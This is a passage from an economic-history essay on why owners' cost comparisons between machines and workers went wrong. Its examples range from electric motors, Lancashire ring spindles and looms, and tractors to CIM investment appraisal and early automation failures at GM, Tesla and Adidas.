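Factory owners appraising a new machine usually counted the fuel or wages it would save and left out its effect on the rest of the factory. When electric motors replaced steam power in American factories between the 1890s and the 1920s, that effect was worth far more than the fuel savings. Accounting writers made the same criticism of appraisals of computer-controlled factories in the 1980s, but there is much less evidence that those factories produced the omitted benefits.

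### The saving in coal

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. Just turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

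The earliest electric motors in factories replaced the steam engine and left the shafts in place. In an 1891 lecture, Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users, but steam was still cheaper for large ones. The owner of a large mill who kept a steam engine that year was probably right about the cost of power.

Some factories then divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that workers could stop a group when nobody needed it. This *group drive* typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so the saving was 0.1 to 0.75 per cent of total cost.

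Under *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor. This wasted even less power, but it usually cost somewhat more to install, and a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Devine estimates that driving the machinery, including equipment and maintenance, probably accounted for about 5 per cent of production cost. An appraisal limited to power would therefore have shown no larger saving than that, even if motors and electricity had been free.

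### Rearranging the factory

Machines that ran off a shaft had to stand in rows beneath it, regardless of the order of production. Unit drive let manufacturers arrange them in that order and move one without disturbing the others. Removing the shafts and belts also made room for overhead cranes and better lighting, and motors ran at a steadier speed than belts, which slipped.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent under electric driving, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. If materials account for half of a factory's costs, a 20 per cent rise in output spreads the other half over more units and cuts the total cost of each unit by about 8 per cent, eleven times the largest fuel saving from group drive. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would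 have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

Manufacturers who were pleased with their motors were probably more likely to report their results, so 20 to 30 per cent may be too high for a typical factory. Devine also says the gains were not automatic. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free, which suggests that many manufacturers needed help to use them well.

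Some of the benefit depended on growth. The Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut changed to unit drive mainly because the old system had made it hard to expand, according to a case study that Devine cites. An appraisal that held output fixed would have assigned no value to easier expansion.

### Forty years to replace steam

The table combines Devine's figures with estimates for 1889 and 1904 from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

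| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Many of the owners who waited had good reasons. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that much of the delay occurred because replacing a serviceable steam or water-powered factory was unprofitable. Motors were also expensive, and Erskine (1906), in *Electric Power Transmission in Works and Factories*, says that owners had held off partly because they expected a large fall in price. Machine tools also had to be adapted for unit drive, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30 per cent of their products. The price of electricity from utilities fell substantially after 1914–17, which made it easier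 to run a factory without its own power plant.

A new factory faced fewer of these obstacles because its owner could design the building around motors. An existing factory that added motors to its old shafts got the small saving in power but little of the benefit of rearrangement. Like AT&T's switchboards, the shafts were connected to almost everything else in the building.

The effect was slow to appear in national statistics. *Total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by less than 1 per cent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) linked about half of the acceleration to the growing use of motors that drove machines directly.

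David's estimate compares industries, and the ones that installed the most motors may also have been improving in other ways. David and Wright name rising wages as another cause. After mass immigration from Europe stopped, industrial wages rose, relative to other prices, to between 50 and 70 per cent above their level of a decade earlier. Firms then had more reason to use labour carefully, and new factories made that easier. The two causes are hard to separate, but David and Wright found that productivity accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which fits a technology that almost every factory could use.

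Devine reproduces another series, in which output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919. A forecaster extrapolating from those forty years would have expected new machinery to yield less and less, but output per unit of capital rose by about half over the next ten years.

### Kaplan's criticism of investment appraisal

Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) uses computers to link the design of parts, the machines that make them and the scheduling of the work. In *Techniques for Cost Justifying CIM*, Noble (1989) reported that many companies had avoided CIM because it was complex, risky and hard to justify on cost.

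In a 1986 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?*, the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan argued that companies could keep discounting future savings if they corrected what went into the calculation. They set their hurdle rates too high and assumed that sales and profit margins would hold steady if they did not invest. They also left out the value of better quality, smaller inventories, freed floor space and the flexibility to make different products.

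The accounting writers Howell and Soucy, in 1987 work summarised by Management And Accounting Web, also kept the discounting method but adjusted its inputs. They added that managers often leave out an investment's *terminal value*, its worth at the end of the appraisal period. The recommended remedy for assuming steady sales is a *moving baseline*, a forecast of what will happen to the firm if its competitors invest and it doesn't.

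### One project, four verdicts

A hypothetical factory can buy a computer-controlled production system for $10 million that lasts ten years and saves $1.2 million a year in wages. The firm's cost of capital is 10 per cent, but its hurdle rate is 18 per cent. The example ignores tax and inflation.

At a discount rate of 18 per cent, ten years of wage savings are worth $5.39 million today, so the firm rejects the system. At 10 per cent they are worth $7.37 million, which is still too little to justify the investment.

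Next, suppose the baseline is a decline in profit, because without the system the factory loses orders to better-equipped rivals. Its yearly profit is $50,000 lower in the first year, $100,000 lower in the second, and so on up to $500,000 lower in the tenth. If the system prevents this, it is worth another $1.45 million today.

The system lets the factory hold less stock, which frees a one-time $800,000 at the end of the first year. It also saves $200,000 a year on scrapped parts and $50,000 a year on floor space. Together, these benefits have a present value of $2.26 million.

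| What the appraisal includes | Value today of the benefits | Gain or loss after paying $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wage savings at 18 per cent | $5.39 million | $4.61 million loss |
| Wage savings at 10 per cent | $7.37 million | $2.63 million loss |
| Also the profit lost without the system | $8.83 million | $1.17 million loss |
| Also stock, scrap and floor space | $11.09 million | $1.09 million gain |

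The project passes only when the firm makes all three corrections. With everything included it returns about 12.5 per cent a year, so a firm that kept its 18 per cent hurdle rate would still reject it. A firm whose hurdle rate was 3 percentage points above its cost of capital, the average gap Gormsen and Huber found in large companies, would also reject it.

### What incumbents compare

In *Innovation Killers* (Harvard Business Review, 2008), Clayton Christensen, Stephen Kaufman and Willy Shih argued that misuse of discounting leads managers to underestimate the returns from innovation. They also criticised incumbents for comparing the full cost of a new method with only the *marginal cost* of the old one, which is the extra cost of using what they have already paid for.

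In *The Trap of Marginal Thinking*, Christensen describes telling established companies that a new kind of product needed its own sales force. They answered that creating one would cost too much and that they had to use their existing team. New companies with far less capital hired the people they needed.

This is compatible with Salter's replacement rule, under which an incumbent ignores money already spent. A comparison under that rule takes as its baseline that customers will keep buying what the old equipment makes. If they start to demand more precise parts, and the incumbent needs three years to learn the new method, the old equipment's low operating cost is of little use. The incumbent can then correct its baseline and still follow the rule.

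It is unclear how often incumbents make this mistake. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports that the few published quantitative tests did not confirm Christensen's broader theory of how cheaper, simpler products overthrow leading firms. The tests suggested that complete disruptions are rare and that most managers respond effectively to the threat. Christensen replied that the statistical measures were too blunt. Some firms may still make the accounting error, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that incumbents usually do.

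### The case for strict appraisal

Benefits such as future orders are easy to invent. In the example, a manager who wanted the system could ignore stock, scrap and floor space and claim that, without it, yearly profit would fall by a further $91,000 every year instead of $50,000. That change alone would let the project pass at 10 per cent. Nobody could check the claim after the system was bought, because there would be no way to measure what the factory would have lost without it.

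The savings in stock, scrap and floor space are easier to audit. Discounted at 10 per cent, they and the wage savings are worth $9.64 million, $360,000 less than the system costs. If the firm could also sell the equipment for $1 million after ten years, the project would just pass without any guess about lost orders. Management And Accounting Web also recommends auditing investments afterwards, so that managers have to explain any gap between expected and actual results.

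A high hurdle rate is a cruder defence against optimistic managers, but it can stop expensive failures such as some of General Motors' robots. For a steady saving over ten years, using a rate of 18 per cent instead of 10 is equivalent to cutting the forecast by 27 per cent. If managers habitually exaggerate by that much, the high rate roughly cancels out the exaggeration. But the size of the cut depends on how long the machine lasts. It is about 18 per cent for a five-year project and 37 per cent for a twenty-year one, even if the manager proposing the longer project was more honest.

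A 1996 article by Heard, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, describes head offices raising their hurdle rates because projects look risky, and managers then exaggerating their forecasts more to get approval. Heard reports that manufacturers' return on assets rarely exceeds 60 per cent of the hurdle rate they set, so a manufacturer with a 15 per cent hurdle rate would rarely earn more than 9 per cent.

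Heard's figure is consistent with the view that many forecast benefits never arrive, but can't prove it. The return on all of a company's assets reflects old equipment as well as new projects. A company may also invest to prevent a fall in profit, as in the example, and its return would then stay flat even though the investment was worthwhile.

### Did the computer-controlled factory deliver?

There is little evidence on whether CIM produced the benefits its supporters wanted appraisals to include. Slagmulder, Bruggeman and Van Wassenhove (1995) studied how manufacturers appraised these systems and reported that a growing number of companies were struggling to justify investing in them by the usual methods. This shows how hard the benefits were to measure in advance, but not whether companies obtained them.

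*Integrated Manufacturing*, an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, argues that the assumptions behind computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) were seriously flawed, and that flexible machines could make bad working practices permanent. It recommends that companies reorganise first and buy flexible technology only as a last resort. The article compares CIM with *just-in-time* production, in which each stage makes parts only as the next stage needs them. Both aim to get products through the factory faster, but just-in-time relies mainly on reorganising the work.

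This affects how much of the gain should be attributed to the machine. In 1900 a manufacturer could not freely rearrange a factory while every machine was driven by a shaft, so much of the gain from rearrangement depended on motors. A manufacturer in the 1980s could often cut stock and scrap with the machines already in the building. If reorganisation alone would have produced half of the example's savings in stock, scrap and floor space, only the other half should be attributed to the system. Its $1.09 million gain then becomes a loss of about $40,000, and the factory should reorganise without buying the system.

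## When was the case against the machine right?

Buyers who refused a machine were sometimes right for decades. Lancashire's mill owners had good reasons to buy few ring spindles and hardly any automatic looms before 1914, and many American farmers had good reasons to keep their horses through the 1920s and 1930s. Some companies that did buy, such as General Motors in the 1980s, would have done better to wait.

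It is hard to say how often buyers were right to refuse a machine, because people retell the famous mistakes and forget the sound refusals. Suppose buyers refuse 100 machines and 80 of those refusals are sound. If historians write about half of the 20 mistakes and one in twenty of the sound refusals, readers will hear of ten mistakes and four sound refusals. They will conclude that about 70 per cent of refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

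Automation projects that fail badly also attract attention, so a list of them can't give an error rate either. Better evidence comes from trades where many buyers faced the same choice and left records of their costs.

Hindsight distorts the record too. Sandberg (1974), in *Lancashire in Decline*, found that few people criticised the competence of Lancashire's cotton firms while the industry was growing. After its exports collapsed between the two world wars, historians began to blame the owners for not buying American machines before 1914.

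### Rings and mules

The mule, the older of two spinning machines, spun about five feet of yarn, stopped to wind it up and then started again. A ring frame spun and wound at the same time, so each spindle made about 45 per cent more yarn an hour. Mules also needed skilled men, while lower-paid women could run rings. Yet in 1913 rings made up only 19 per cent of spindles in Britain, compared with 87 per cent in the United States, according to *The Decline of the British Cotton Industry*.

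Rings put more strain on the cotton and therefore needed longer fibres, which cost more. The extra cost depended on the fineness of the yarn, which spinners measured by its *count*, the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound. A higher count meant a finer yarn. Sandberg estimates that at a count of 40, a new British mill saved about 1.5 US cents a pound by spinning warp on rings, before the extra cost of the cotton. Longer fibres added nothing to the cost below a count of 28 but about 2 cents a pound at around 40. On these figures, rings were the better purchase for warp up to a count of slightly under 40, and for weft up to the low 40s.

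British owners bought rings for roughly that range. The wage list that covered almost all British ring spinning from 1912 adjusted rates only up to a count of 43, probably because hardly anyone spun finer yarn on rings. American mills used rings for much finer yarn, but rings also saved them more in labour, about 2.4 cents a pound at a count of 40 compared with 1.6 cents in Britain.

It is harder to explain why British owners kept mules that were already spinning coarse yarn. Salter's replacement rule justified switching to rings only if their total cost was lower than the cost of operating the mules. Sandberg calculated the yearly return on replacing the mules with rings.

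| What the calculation includes | Return at count 10 | Return at count 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring frames only | 26% | 21% |
| Also the cost of converting the mill | 12% | 10% |
| Also working at 90% of capacity | 10.3% | – |
| Also working at 75% of capacity | 8% | – |
| Also working at 50% of capacity | 3.3% | – |

The second row accounts for most of the difference. A ring frame cost about $1.80 a spindle, and Sandberg adds another $1.82 for closing the mill for four months, altering the building, buying extra preparatory machinery and writing off spare parts. He calls any such estimate an educated guess. If these extra costs were really half as large, the return at full capacity was about 14 to 17 per cent, compared with the 6 per cent or so that leading spinning firms were paying on their preferred shares, and owners missed a good investment.

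Few owners could count on running at full capacity, however. When demand fell, Lancashire firms normally agreed to work shorter hours together, whatever equipment they had, so a mill with rings could not use its lower running costs to win orders from mills with mules. It still had to pay for the new frames.

Sandberg estimates that American owners earned about the same return from scrapping working mules as British owners would have, but the Americans scrapped many more. He suggests they did so because they expected to run their mills closer to capacity and wanted to get rid of the mule spinners' unions, which had led several strikes. He does not claim to have proved that both groups were right, but he thinks that at worst the British passed up a marginally good investment or the Americans made a marginally poor one.

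### Automatic looms

The case against automatic looms was stronger, although it depended on how many looms a British weaver would agree to tend. An ordinary power loom kept running when a warp thread broke, so somebody had to watch it, and a weaver had to refill the shuttle by hand. The Northrop loom, which went on sale in America in 1894, refilled the shuttle automatically and stopped when a warp thread broke, but it cost almost three times as much as an ordinary loom. By 1914 it made up about 40 per cent of looms in New England and half of those in the American South. Lancashire had at most 10,000 automatic looms out of 805,000.

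Sandberg started from figures that an English visitor collected in two New England mills in 1903. Labour for 5,400 yards of cloth cost $13.79 with automatic looms and $20.67 with ordinary ones. An owner buying new looms anyway would have earned about 11 per cent a year on the extra cost of automatic ones.

In Britain the labour saving was smaller, because weavers accepted a smaller increase in the number of looms they minded. Sandberg puts the return at about 10 per cent with the looms always in use and 6.6 per cent with them in use 80 per cent of the time. If the owner also wrote off the looms at 10 per cent a year instead of 7, the return fell to 3.6 per cent. These estimates are rough, since he had to use British work loads from 1936. But weavers at Ashton Brothers of Hyde, which opened a large shed of Northrop looms in 1903, did strike over wages and work loads on the new looms, in 1904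 and again for three months in 1908.

If British weavers had moved from four ordinary looms to 20 automatic ones for the same weekly pay, the return on the automatic looms would have been about 32 per cent. The owners were therefore right to refuse them only while the weavers' terms lasted. Similarly, the hand loom had kept its cost advantage only while weavers accepted very low pay.

Automatic looms would have proved an even worse investment after the war. British weaving sheds worked at 71 per cent of capacity in 1922 and 54 per cent in 1930, so an owner who had bought the looms in 1913 would have been paying for idle machines during much of the looms' working life. The looms could not have helped the industry's exports much either. Sandberg estimates that automatic looms earning a 12 per cent return would have allowed a price cut of about 0.04 cents on a yard of cloth that sold for about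 5 cents.

Lancashire's choice of the mule was a poor guide to the future of the world's cotton industry. By the Second World War the mule had almost disappeared from the United States, and ring spinning eventually replaced it nearly everywhere.

### Should the owners have reorganised the industry?

Most Lancashire firms either spun yarn or wove it, so spinners had to ship yarn to weavers. Mules wound yarn into light packages, but ring frames wound it onto wooden bobbins that weighed twice as much as the yarn. Each pound of ring yarn therefore meant carrying three pounds to the weaver and two pounds of empty bobbin back.

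Lazonick (1981), in *Factor Costs and the Diffusion of Ring Spinning in Britain*, argued that Sandberg's analysis had serious problems. He estimated that the labour saving from rings exceeded the extra cost of transport by less than 25 per cent, which gave a separate spinning firm little reason to buy them. He agreed that owners had responded correctly to the costs they faced, and thought they did well as managers. But he said they "failed as entrepreneurs", as quoted by Ciliberto (2010) in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?*, because they treated the division between spinning and weaving as fixed. A firm that did both on one site would have had no transport cost.

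In 1984 Gary Saxonhouse and Gavin Wright disputed the importance of transport. Japanese firms had switched to ring spinning although they never wove more than 30 per cent of their own yarn. Lancashire machine-makers also sold ring frames that wound yarn onto light paper tubes, but local mills bought hardly any.

Leunig (2000), in *New Answers to Old Questions*, tested the argument by comparing spinning firms that had weavers nearby with those that did not. In Blackburn, for example, each of the eight separate spinning mills had more than 20 weaving mills within half a mile. The table gives his estimates of how often firms chose rings when they bought spindles for coarse yarn between 1880 and 1906.

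| Type of firm | Rings as a share of new coarse-yarn spindles |
|---|---|
| Spun and wove its own yarn | 75% |
| In a district with plenty of weavers | 71% |
| In Oldham, which had few weavers | 18% |

The 71 per cent figure includes some firms that did their own weaving, which makes the first two groups look more alike than they were. The gap between them and Oldham is still too large to dismiss. Lazonick was therefore right that transport discouraged some firms from buying rings, but they did not need to merge with a weaver if one was already nearby.

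Transport was also a fairly small part of the explanation. Leunig calculates that removing the extra transport cost would have cut the number of mule spindles in Lancashire by only 8 per cent. Much more depended on what customers wanted. Lancashire spun 42 to 44 per cent of its yarn at counts above 40, depending on the source, compared with 8 per cent in the United States. It also exported a lot of yarn, for which light packages mattered even more. Fine yarn and yarn for export together made up slightly more than half of its output.

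Ciliberto went through trade directories firm by firm and found that 23 of the first 25 firms to report using rings, all by 1890, did no weaving. Integrated firms began buying rings in large numbers only after 1902, when the Northrop loom reached Britain. He concludes that their owners understood that automatic looms worked best with strong ring yarn. The timing fits this explanation, but Lancashire installed so few automatic looms that many of these firms must have bought rings for other reasons.

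Historians still disagree about whether a reorganised industry would have done better. Leunig found that integrated firms bought rings about as often as separate spinning firms near weavers, but neither group bought many automatic looms, so his comparison cannot show how much Lancashire would have gained from the large firms Lazonick wanted, which would have installed both machines together. The industry was becoming less integrated. According to Ciliberto, the share of spindles owned by firms that only spun rose from 64 per cent in 1890 to 79 per cent in 1910. Some of their owners may have lacked imagination, but so many are unlikely to have overlooked a large and easy profit.

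The importance of cotton quality is also unsettled. Saxonhouse and Wright thought Lancashire mills favored mules because they could spin cheaper, poorer cotton. Leunig, in *Can Profitable Arbitrage Opportunities in the Raw Cotton Market...*, used new price data to argue that mills could save little by switching between types of cotton. Saxonhouse and Wright (2010), in *National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms*, later used British machine-makers' records to trace rings and mules over more than 50 years. They found that the two competed while both kept improving, so an owner who bought a mule in 1905 was not buying an obsolete machine.

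### Tractors and horses

In 1920, American farms had about 250,000 tractors and about 25 million horses and mules. Tractors took until about 1960 to replace nearly all of the animals.

Farm economists compared tractors with horses by setting a tractor's fuel, repairs, interest and loss of value against the feed and care of the horses it replaced. Much depended on how many horses it replaced. Early tractors could plough, but they were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, so a farmer who bought one usually had to keep feeding most of his horses as well. The comparison changed after 1924, when International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a tractor designed to work between rows. Rubber tyres, which became common in the 1930s, made tractors faster and more useful on roads.

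In their 2001 history of the tractor, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode stressed that horses also became cheaper as tractors spread, because farmers could not quickly reduce the number of horses in the country. Lower horse prices weakened the case for buying a tractor. Horses also ate crops that the farmer grew, while tractor fuel cost cash, so horses became more attractive when crop prices collapsed in the early 1920s and again in the 1930s. Olmstead and Rhode also treated farm size and tractor ownership as influencing each other, because a farmer who bought a tractor could work more land. A calculation based on the farm's existing acreage therefore understated what the tractor was worth.

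Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri asked in a 2014 article whether such slow adoption required any mistakes. They built a model in which farmers know what each method costs and always choose the cheaper one, and ran it with actual wages, tractor prices and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960. The model's farmers adopted tractors about as slowly as real ones had. Tractors kept improving, but wages had more influence on adoption. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, and farm wages rose strongly only from the 1940s.

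A good fit does not prove that individual farmers chose well, since some may have bought too early and others too late. The historian Sally Clarke argued that many Corn Belt farmers of the 1920s had enough land for a tractor to pay but did not want to go into debt when crop prices were so uncertain. In her account, they bought more readily once New Deal programmes steadied prices and made credit easier to get. Avoiding debt was still a reasonable motive for waiting, but a calculation of average costs would leave it out.

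### Machines bought too early

Companies that automate too early can lose far more than they would by waiting. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment in the 1980s, much of it on automation. At its Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, robots painted one another instead of the cars. Researchers from MIT found that GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed about 31 hours of labour to assemble a car. A California plant that Toyota ran jointly with GM needed about 19 hours, with much less new technology. GM's share of the American car market fell from about 46 per cent in 1980 to about 35 per cent in 1990, although robots were only one of its problems.

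Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. It was making only about 2,000 a week at the end of March 2018, partly because its robots could not do some simple jobs reliably. One robot kept failing to pick up the soft fibreglass mats it was meant to place on top of battery packs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the excessive automation his mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed some of the automation, added an assembly line in a tent with many more workers, and reached its target at the end of June. It lost more than $700 million in each of the first two quarters of 2018.

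In both cases the machines could not do the work well enough, so even very high wages would not have justified buying them. A forecaster should ask whether newer machines can do the same job. Robots now do most of the welding and painting in modern car factories, including Tesla's, while people still do much of the final assembly, where parts are soft, flexible or hard to reach.

Walmart's shelf-scanning robots worked, and by 2020 the company had put them in about 500 stores to find missing stock and wrong prices. That November it ended its contract with the maker, Bossa Nova Robotics. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Walmart had found simpler ways to get similar results. Online orders had grown during the pandemic, so more employees were already walking the aisles to collect goods, and they could check the shelves as they went at almost no extra cost. By 2022 Walmart's warehouse chain,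 Sam's Club, had fitted scanners to the robotic floor cleaners in its nearly 600 stores. Those machines already travelled the aisles, so machine scanning became cheap too.

Adidas opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany in 2016 and near Atlanta in 2017. Each was meant to make about 500,000 pairs of shoes a year close to customers, while the company sold more than 400 million pairs a year. The factories could make only a limited range of designs, and in November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia, where it already had most of its production and expertise. One limit on automated shoemaking has since eased. In 2024 the Swiss company On began selling a running shoe whose upper part is sprayed on by a robot arm in about three minutes, without sewing.

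Reversals like these, and cases where companies rehired people they had replaced with AI, are evidence only about a particular machine at a particular time. A machine that was too expensive can become worthwhile when wages rise or it gets cheaper, but if it couldn't do the job, the problem lasts until somebody builds a better one.

### Why wait for a machine that already pays?

In a 1976 article on technological expectations, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that a firm may sensibly put off buying a profitable machine if it expects a better one soon. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, lasts indefinitely and saves $12,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those savings are worth $120,000 today, so the firm gains $20,000 by buying it. But if the price is falling by 20 per cent a year, the firm would gain more by waiting a year.

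| Year of purchase | Price | Gain, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| After 1 year | $80,000 | $36,400 |
| After 2 years | $64,000 | $46,300 |
| After 3 years | $51,200 | $51,700 |
| After 4 years | $41,000 | $54,000 |
| After 5 years | $32,800 | $54,200 |
| After 6 years | $26,200 | $52,900 |

The best time to buy is in five years, even though the machine would be profitable if bought today. Waiting makes sense as long as a year's interest on the price, plus the expected fall in the price, exceeds what the machine would save that year. By waiting the first year, the buyer avoids $10,000 in interest and a $20,000 fall in price, and gives up $12,000 in savings.

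Sandberg's calculation for ring spindles roughly allowed for this. He charged the new frames 10 per cent a year for upkeep, wear and obsolescence, partly because an owner who kept his old mules could still replace them later with newer rings.

Waiting can also pay when the price isn't expected to change. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained the value of delaying a purchase that the buyer can't undo. Suppose the machine stays at $100,000 and has no resale value. It will save either $18,000 or $6,000 a year, with equal probability, and the buyer will know which after a year. The average saving is still $12,000, so buying now still brings an expected gain of $20,000. A buyer who waits will buy only if the saving is $18,000, which gives an even chance of an $80,000 gain a year from now, worth about $36,400 today.

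If the saving were still uncertain by $6,000 either way, it would have to average $15,000 before buying at once was as good as waiting. The firm should therefore require a return of 15 per cent, even though its capital costs 10 per cent. This caution may explain some of the gap Gormsen and Huber found between companies' hurdle rates and their cost of capital, but it makes sense only for purchases a firm can postpone.

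Both examples assume that waiting costs the firm only the savings it gives up. A firm that needs several years to learn to use the machine, or that would lose customers to a rival while it waited, should buy sooner.

A buyer who is waiting for these reasons may quickly decide to buy. In the first example, if the price stopped falling after two years, the machine would cost $64,000 and save $12,000 a year, and the buyer would have no reason to keep waiting. Sales could therefore jump just when the price stopped falling. A forecaster who assumed that buyers had stayed away because the machine was unprofitable would not expect this jump.

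## Which errors recur, and in which direction?

People who compared the costs of machines and workers made mistakes in both directions. They made machines look too expensive mainly by assuming that prices, wages and the amount of work would stay the same, and too cheap by leaving out much of the cost of putting a machine to use.

| Case | What people compared | Were the sums right at the time? | What changed later | How long the verdict lasted |
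|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, 1830s–50s | Reaper's price and one farm's harvest wages | Yes for a small farm acting alone | Wages, farm size, design | About 20 years in the United States |
| Power loom, from 1784 | Cost of cloth woven by hand and by power | Yes until about 1803 for plain cotton, much later for linen | Loom speed, warp dressing, weavers' pay | About 20 years for plain cotton, 70 for Ulster linen |
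| Difference Engine, 1842 | Cost of finishing it and value of its tables | Probably | Electronics, demand for calculation | About a century |
| Compilers, 1950s | Computer time and programmers' time | Plausibly, for some programs | Price of computing | Two to seven years in a worked example |
| Telephone switching, 1900s | Yearly cost of automatic and manual exchanges | Probably for AT&T, less so for new networks | Equipment, numbering, network size | Until 1917 in large cities, up to 1978 in small places |
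| Machine translation, 1966 | Corrected machine output and contract translators | Yes for the Air Force, doubtful for uncorrected output | Statistical and neural methods | About 10 years for weather bulletins, nearly 50 for general text |
| Electric motors, 1890s | Cost of steam and electric power | Often, but only for power | Factory layout, price of electricity | 20 to 30 years |
| Computer-controlled factories, 1980s | Price of the system and wages saved | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
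| Ring spindles, before 1914 | Cost of yarn spun on rings and mules | Mostly | Export markets, both machines | Several decades |
| Automatic looms, before 1914 | Extra cost of the loom and wages saved | Yes, on the terms British weavers accepted | Export markets | At least until the 1930s |
| Tractors, 1920s–30s | Yearly cost of tractors and horses | Yes on many farms | Tractor design, farm wages | Up to about 20 years |

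A conclusion based on correct calculations could still become outdated. The advice against the Difference Engine held for a century, but a correct argument against a compiler could stop holding within two years because computing was getting cheaper so quickly. These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often refusals to invest in automation were wrong.

### Errors that make a machine look too expensive

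Some forecasters assumed the machine's price and quality would stay the same. In 1910 AT&T's chief engineer expected automatic exchanges to be even less suitable in the future than they were then, but in 1917 the company was recommending them for large cities.

Ulster wove linen by hand in 1840, and a forecaster who expected that to continue would have made the mistake of *treating wages as fixed*. A change in wages can also change the design of the machine. In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Allen builds his account of the power loom on this idea, though he notes that later theorists found it holds only under certain conditions. Where it does hold, a forecaster who allows for rising wages but assumes today's machine will still predict too little automation.

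People also *treated the volume of work as fixed*, as Airy did when he considered only the tables an observatory needed. Between 1902 and 1937 the number of American telephone calls grew about sixfold, according to Feigenbaum and Gross. An engineer who compared automatic switches with the operators of 1902 would have left out most of the calls the switches would later connect.

Another mistake is to *price the machine inside an organisation built for hand work*, for example by pricing an electric motor to drive a factory's old shafts. That price may be right for the existing factory but wrong for a new one. When the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it also planned extensive changes to its workflow, taxpayer services and job locations. Hybrid seed corn, by contrast, required no dramatic change in farming, and farmers adopted it quickly where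 it suited local conditions.

*Leaving out benefits* mattered most for electric motors, because the extra output from using them was worth far more than the coal they saved. Comparing the cost of Babbage's engine with clerks' wages likewise leaves out the value of accuracy, although his supporters probably overestimated it.

Finally, people *generalised from one buyer or use to all*. Many readers of the 1966 report on machine translation decided that the whole idea was hopeless, although the committee had examined only scientific text. Buyers can also differ greatly from one another. By 1940, nearly all the largest American cities had begun converting to automatic telephone switching, but very few small towns had.

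### Errors that make a machine look too cheap

*Ignoring integration* means counting the cost of the machine but not of the other changes it requires. Sandberg estimated that those changes cost a Lancashire mill about as much as the ring frames. A telephone exchange needed temporary operators before it converted, to fill jobs that were about to disappear.

*Ignoring maintenance* can be just as expensive. Buckley estimated that extra staff, maintenance and capital costs at a large telephone exchange used up about two-thirds of the saving in operators' pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found that American telephone companies employed more managers and quality-control staff after a city converted, though from a low base.

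The error of *ignoring checking* was largest in machine translation, where the Air Force spent far more on correcting the text than on running the computer. The General Register Office seems to have paid to produce some of its life tables twice, once by engine and once by hand.

*Ignoring idle capacity* means assuming the machine will always have work. Lancashire's slump between the wars would have ruined the return on an automatic loom. Competition can leave a machine short of work even without a slump. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 2021 study by Macher and colleagues, which found that cement plants facing more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. The study attributes this to those plants' lower sales, which make the cost harder to recover.

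*Ignoring the response of wages* means comparing the machine's cost with what workers earned before it arrived. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that hand weavers' wages fell so low that, for low-grade cloth, there was "scarcely any saving in machine production". Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. Low wages may not last, however. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Allen describes, they encourage firms to invent new tasks for people, which can stabilize jobs and pay.

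### How well do people forecast costs?

Few people who rejected looms or switchboards left price forecasts that we can check. Energy researchers did, and they mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of the cost of installing solar power. Nine teams had made them with the kind of computer models governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection reached 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

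These differences grow large over ten years. A solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate of decline, and $54 at 6 per cent a year. At the actual rate it cost about $20. An error of this size would badly distort a forecast of automation. If a machine costs twice as much as the workers it would replace and wages stay the same, it breaks even after 26 years if its cost falls by 2.6 per cent a year, and after a little over four years if its cost falls by 15 per cent a year.

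The modelling teams described their results as projections under particular scenarios, not as forecasts. But many of their models set a minimum price for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues found no evidence to support these minimums, which in effect assume that the technology stops improving after a certain point. The models also limited how fast solar power could spread.

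A simple formula would have done better. *Wright's law* predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost = A × X^(−b)

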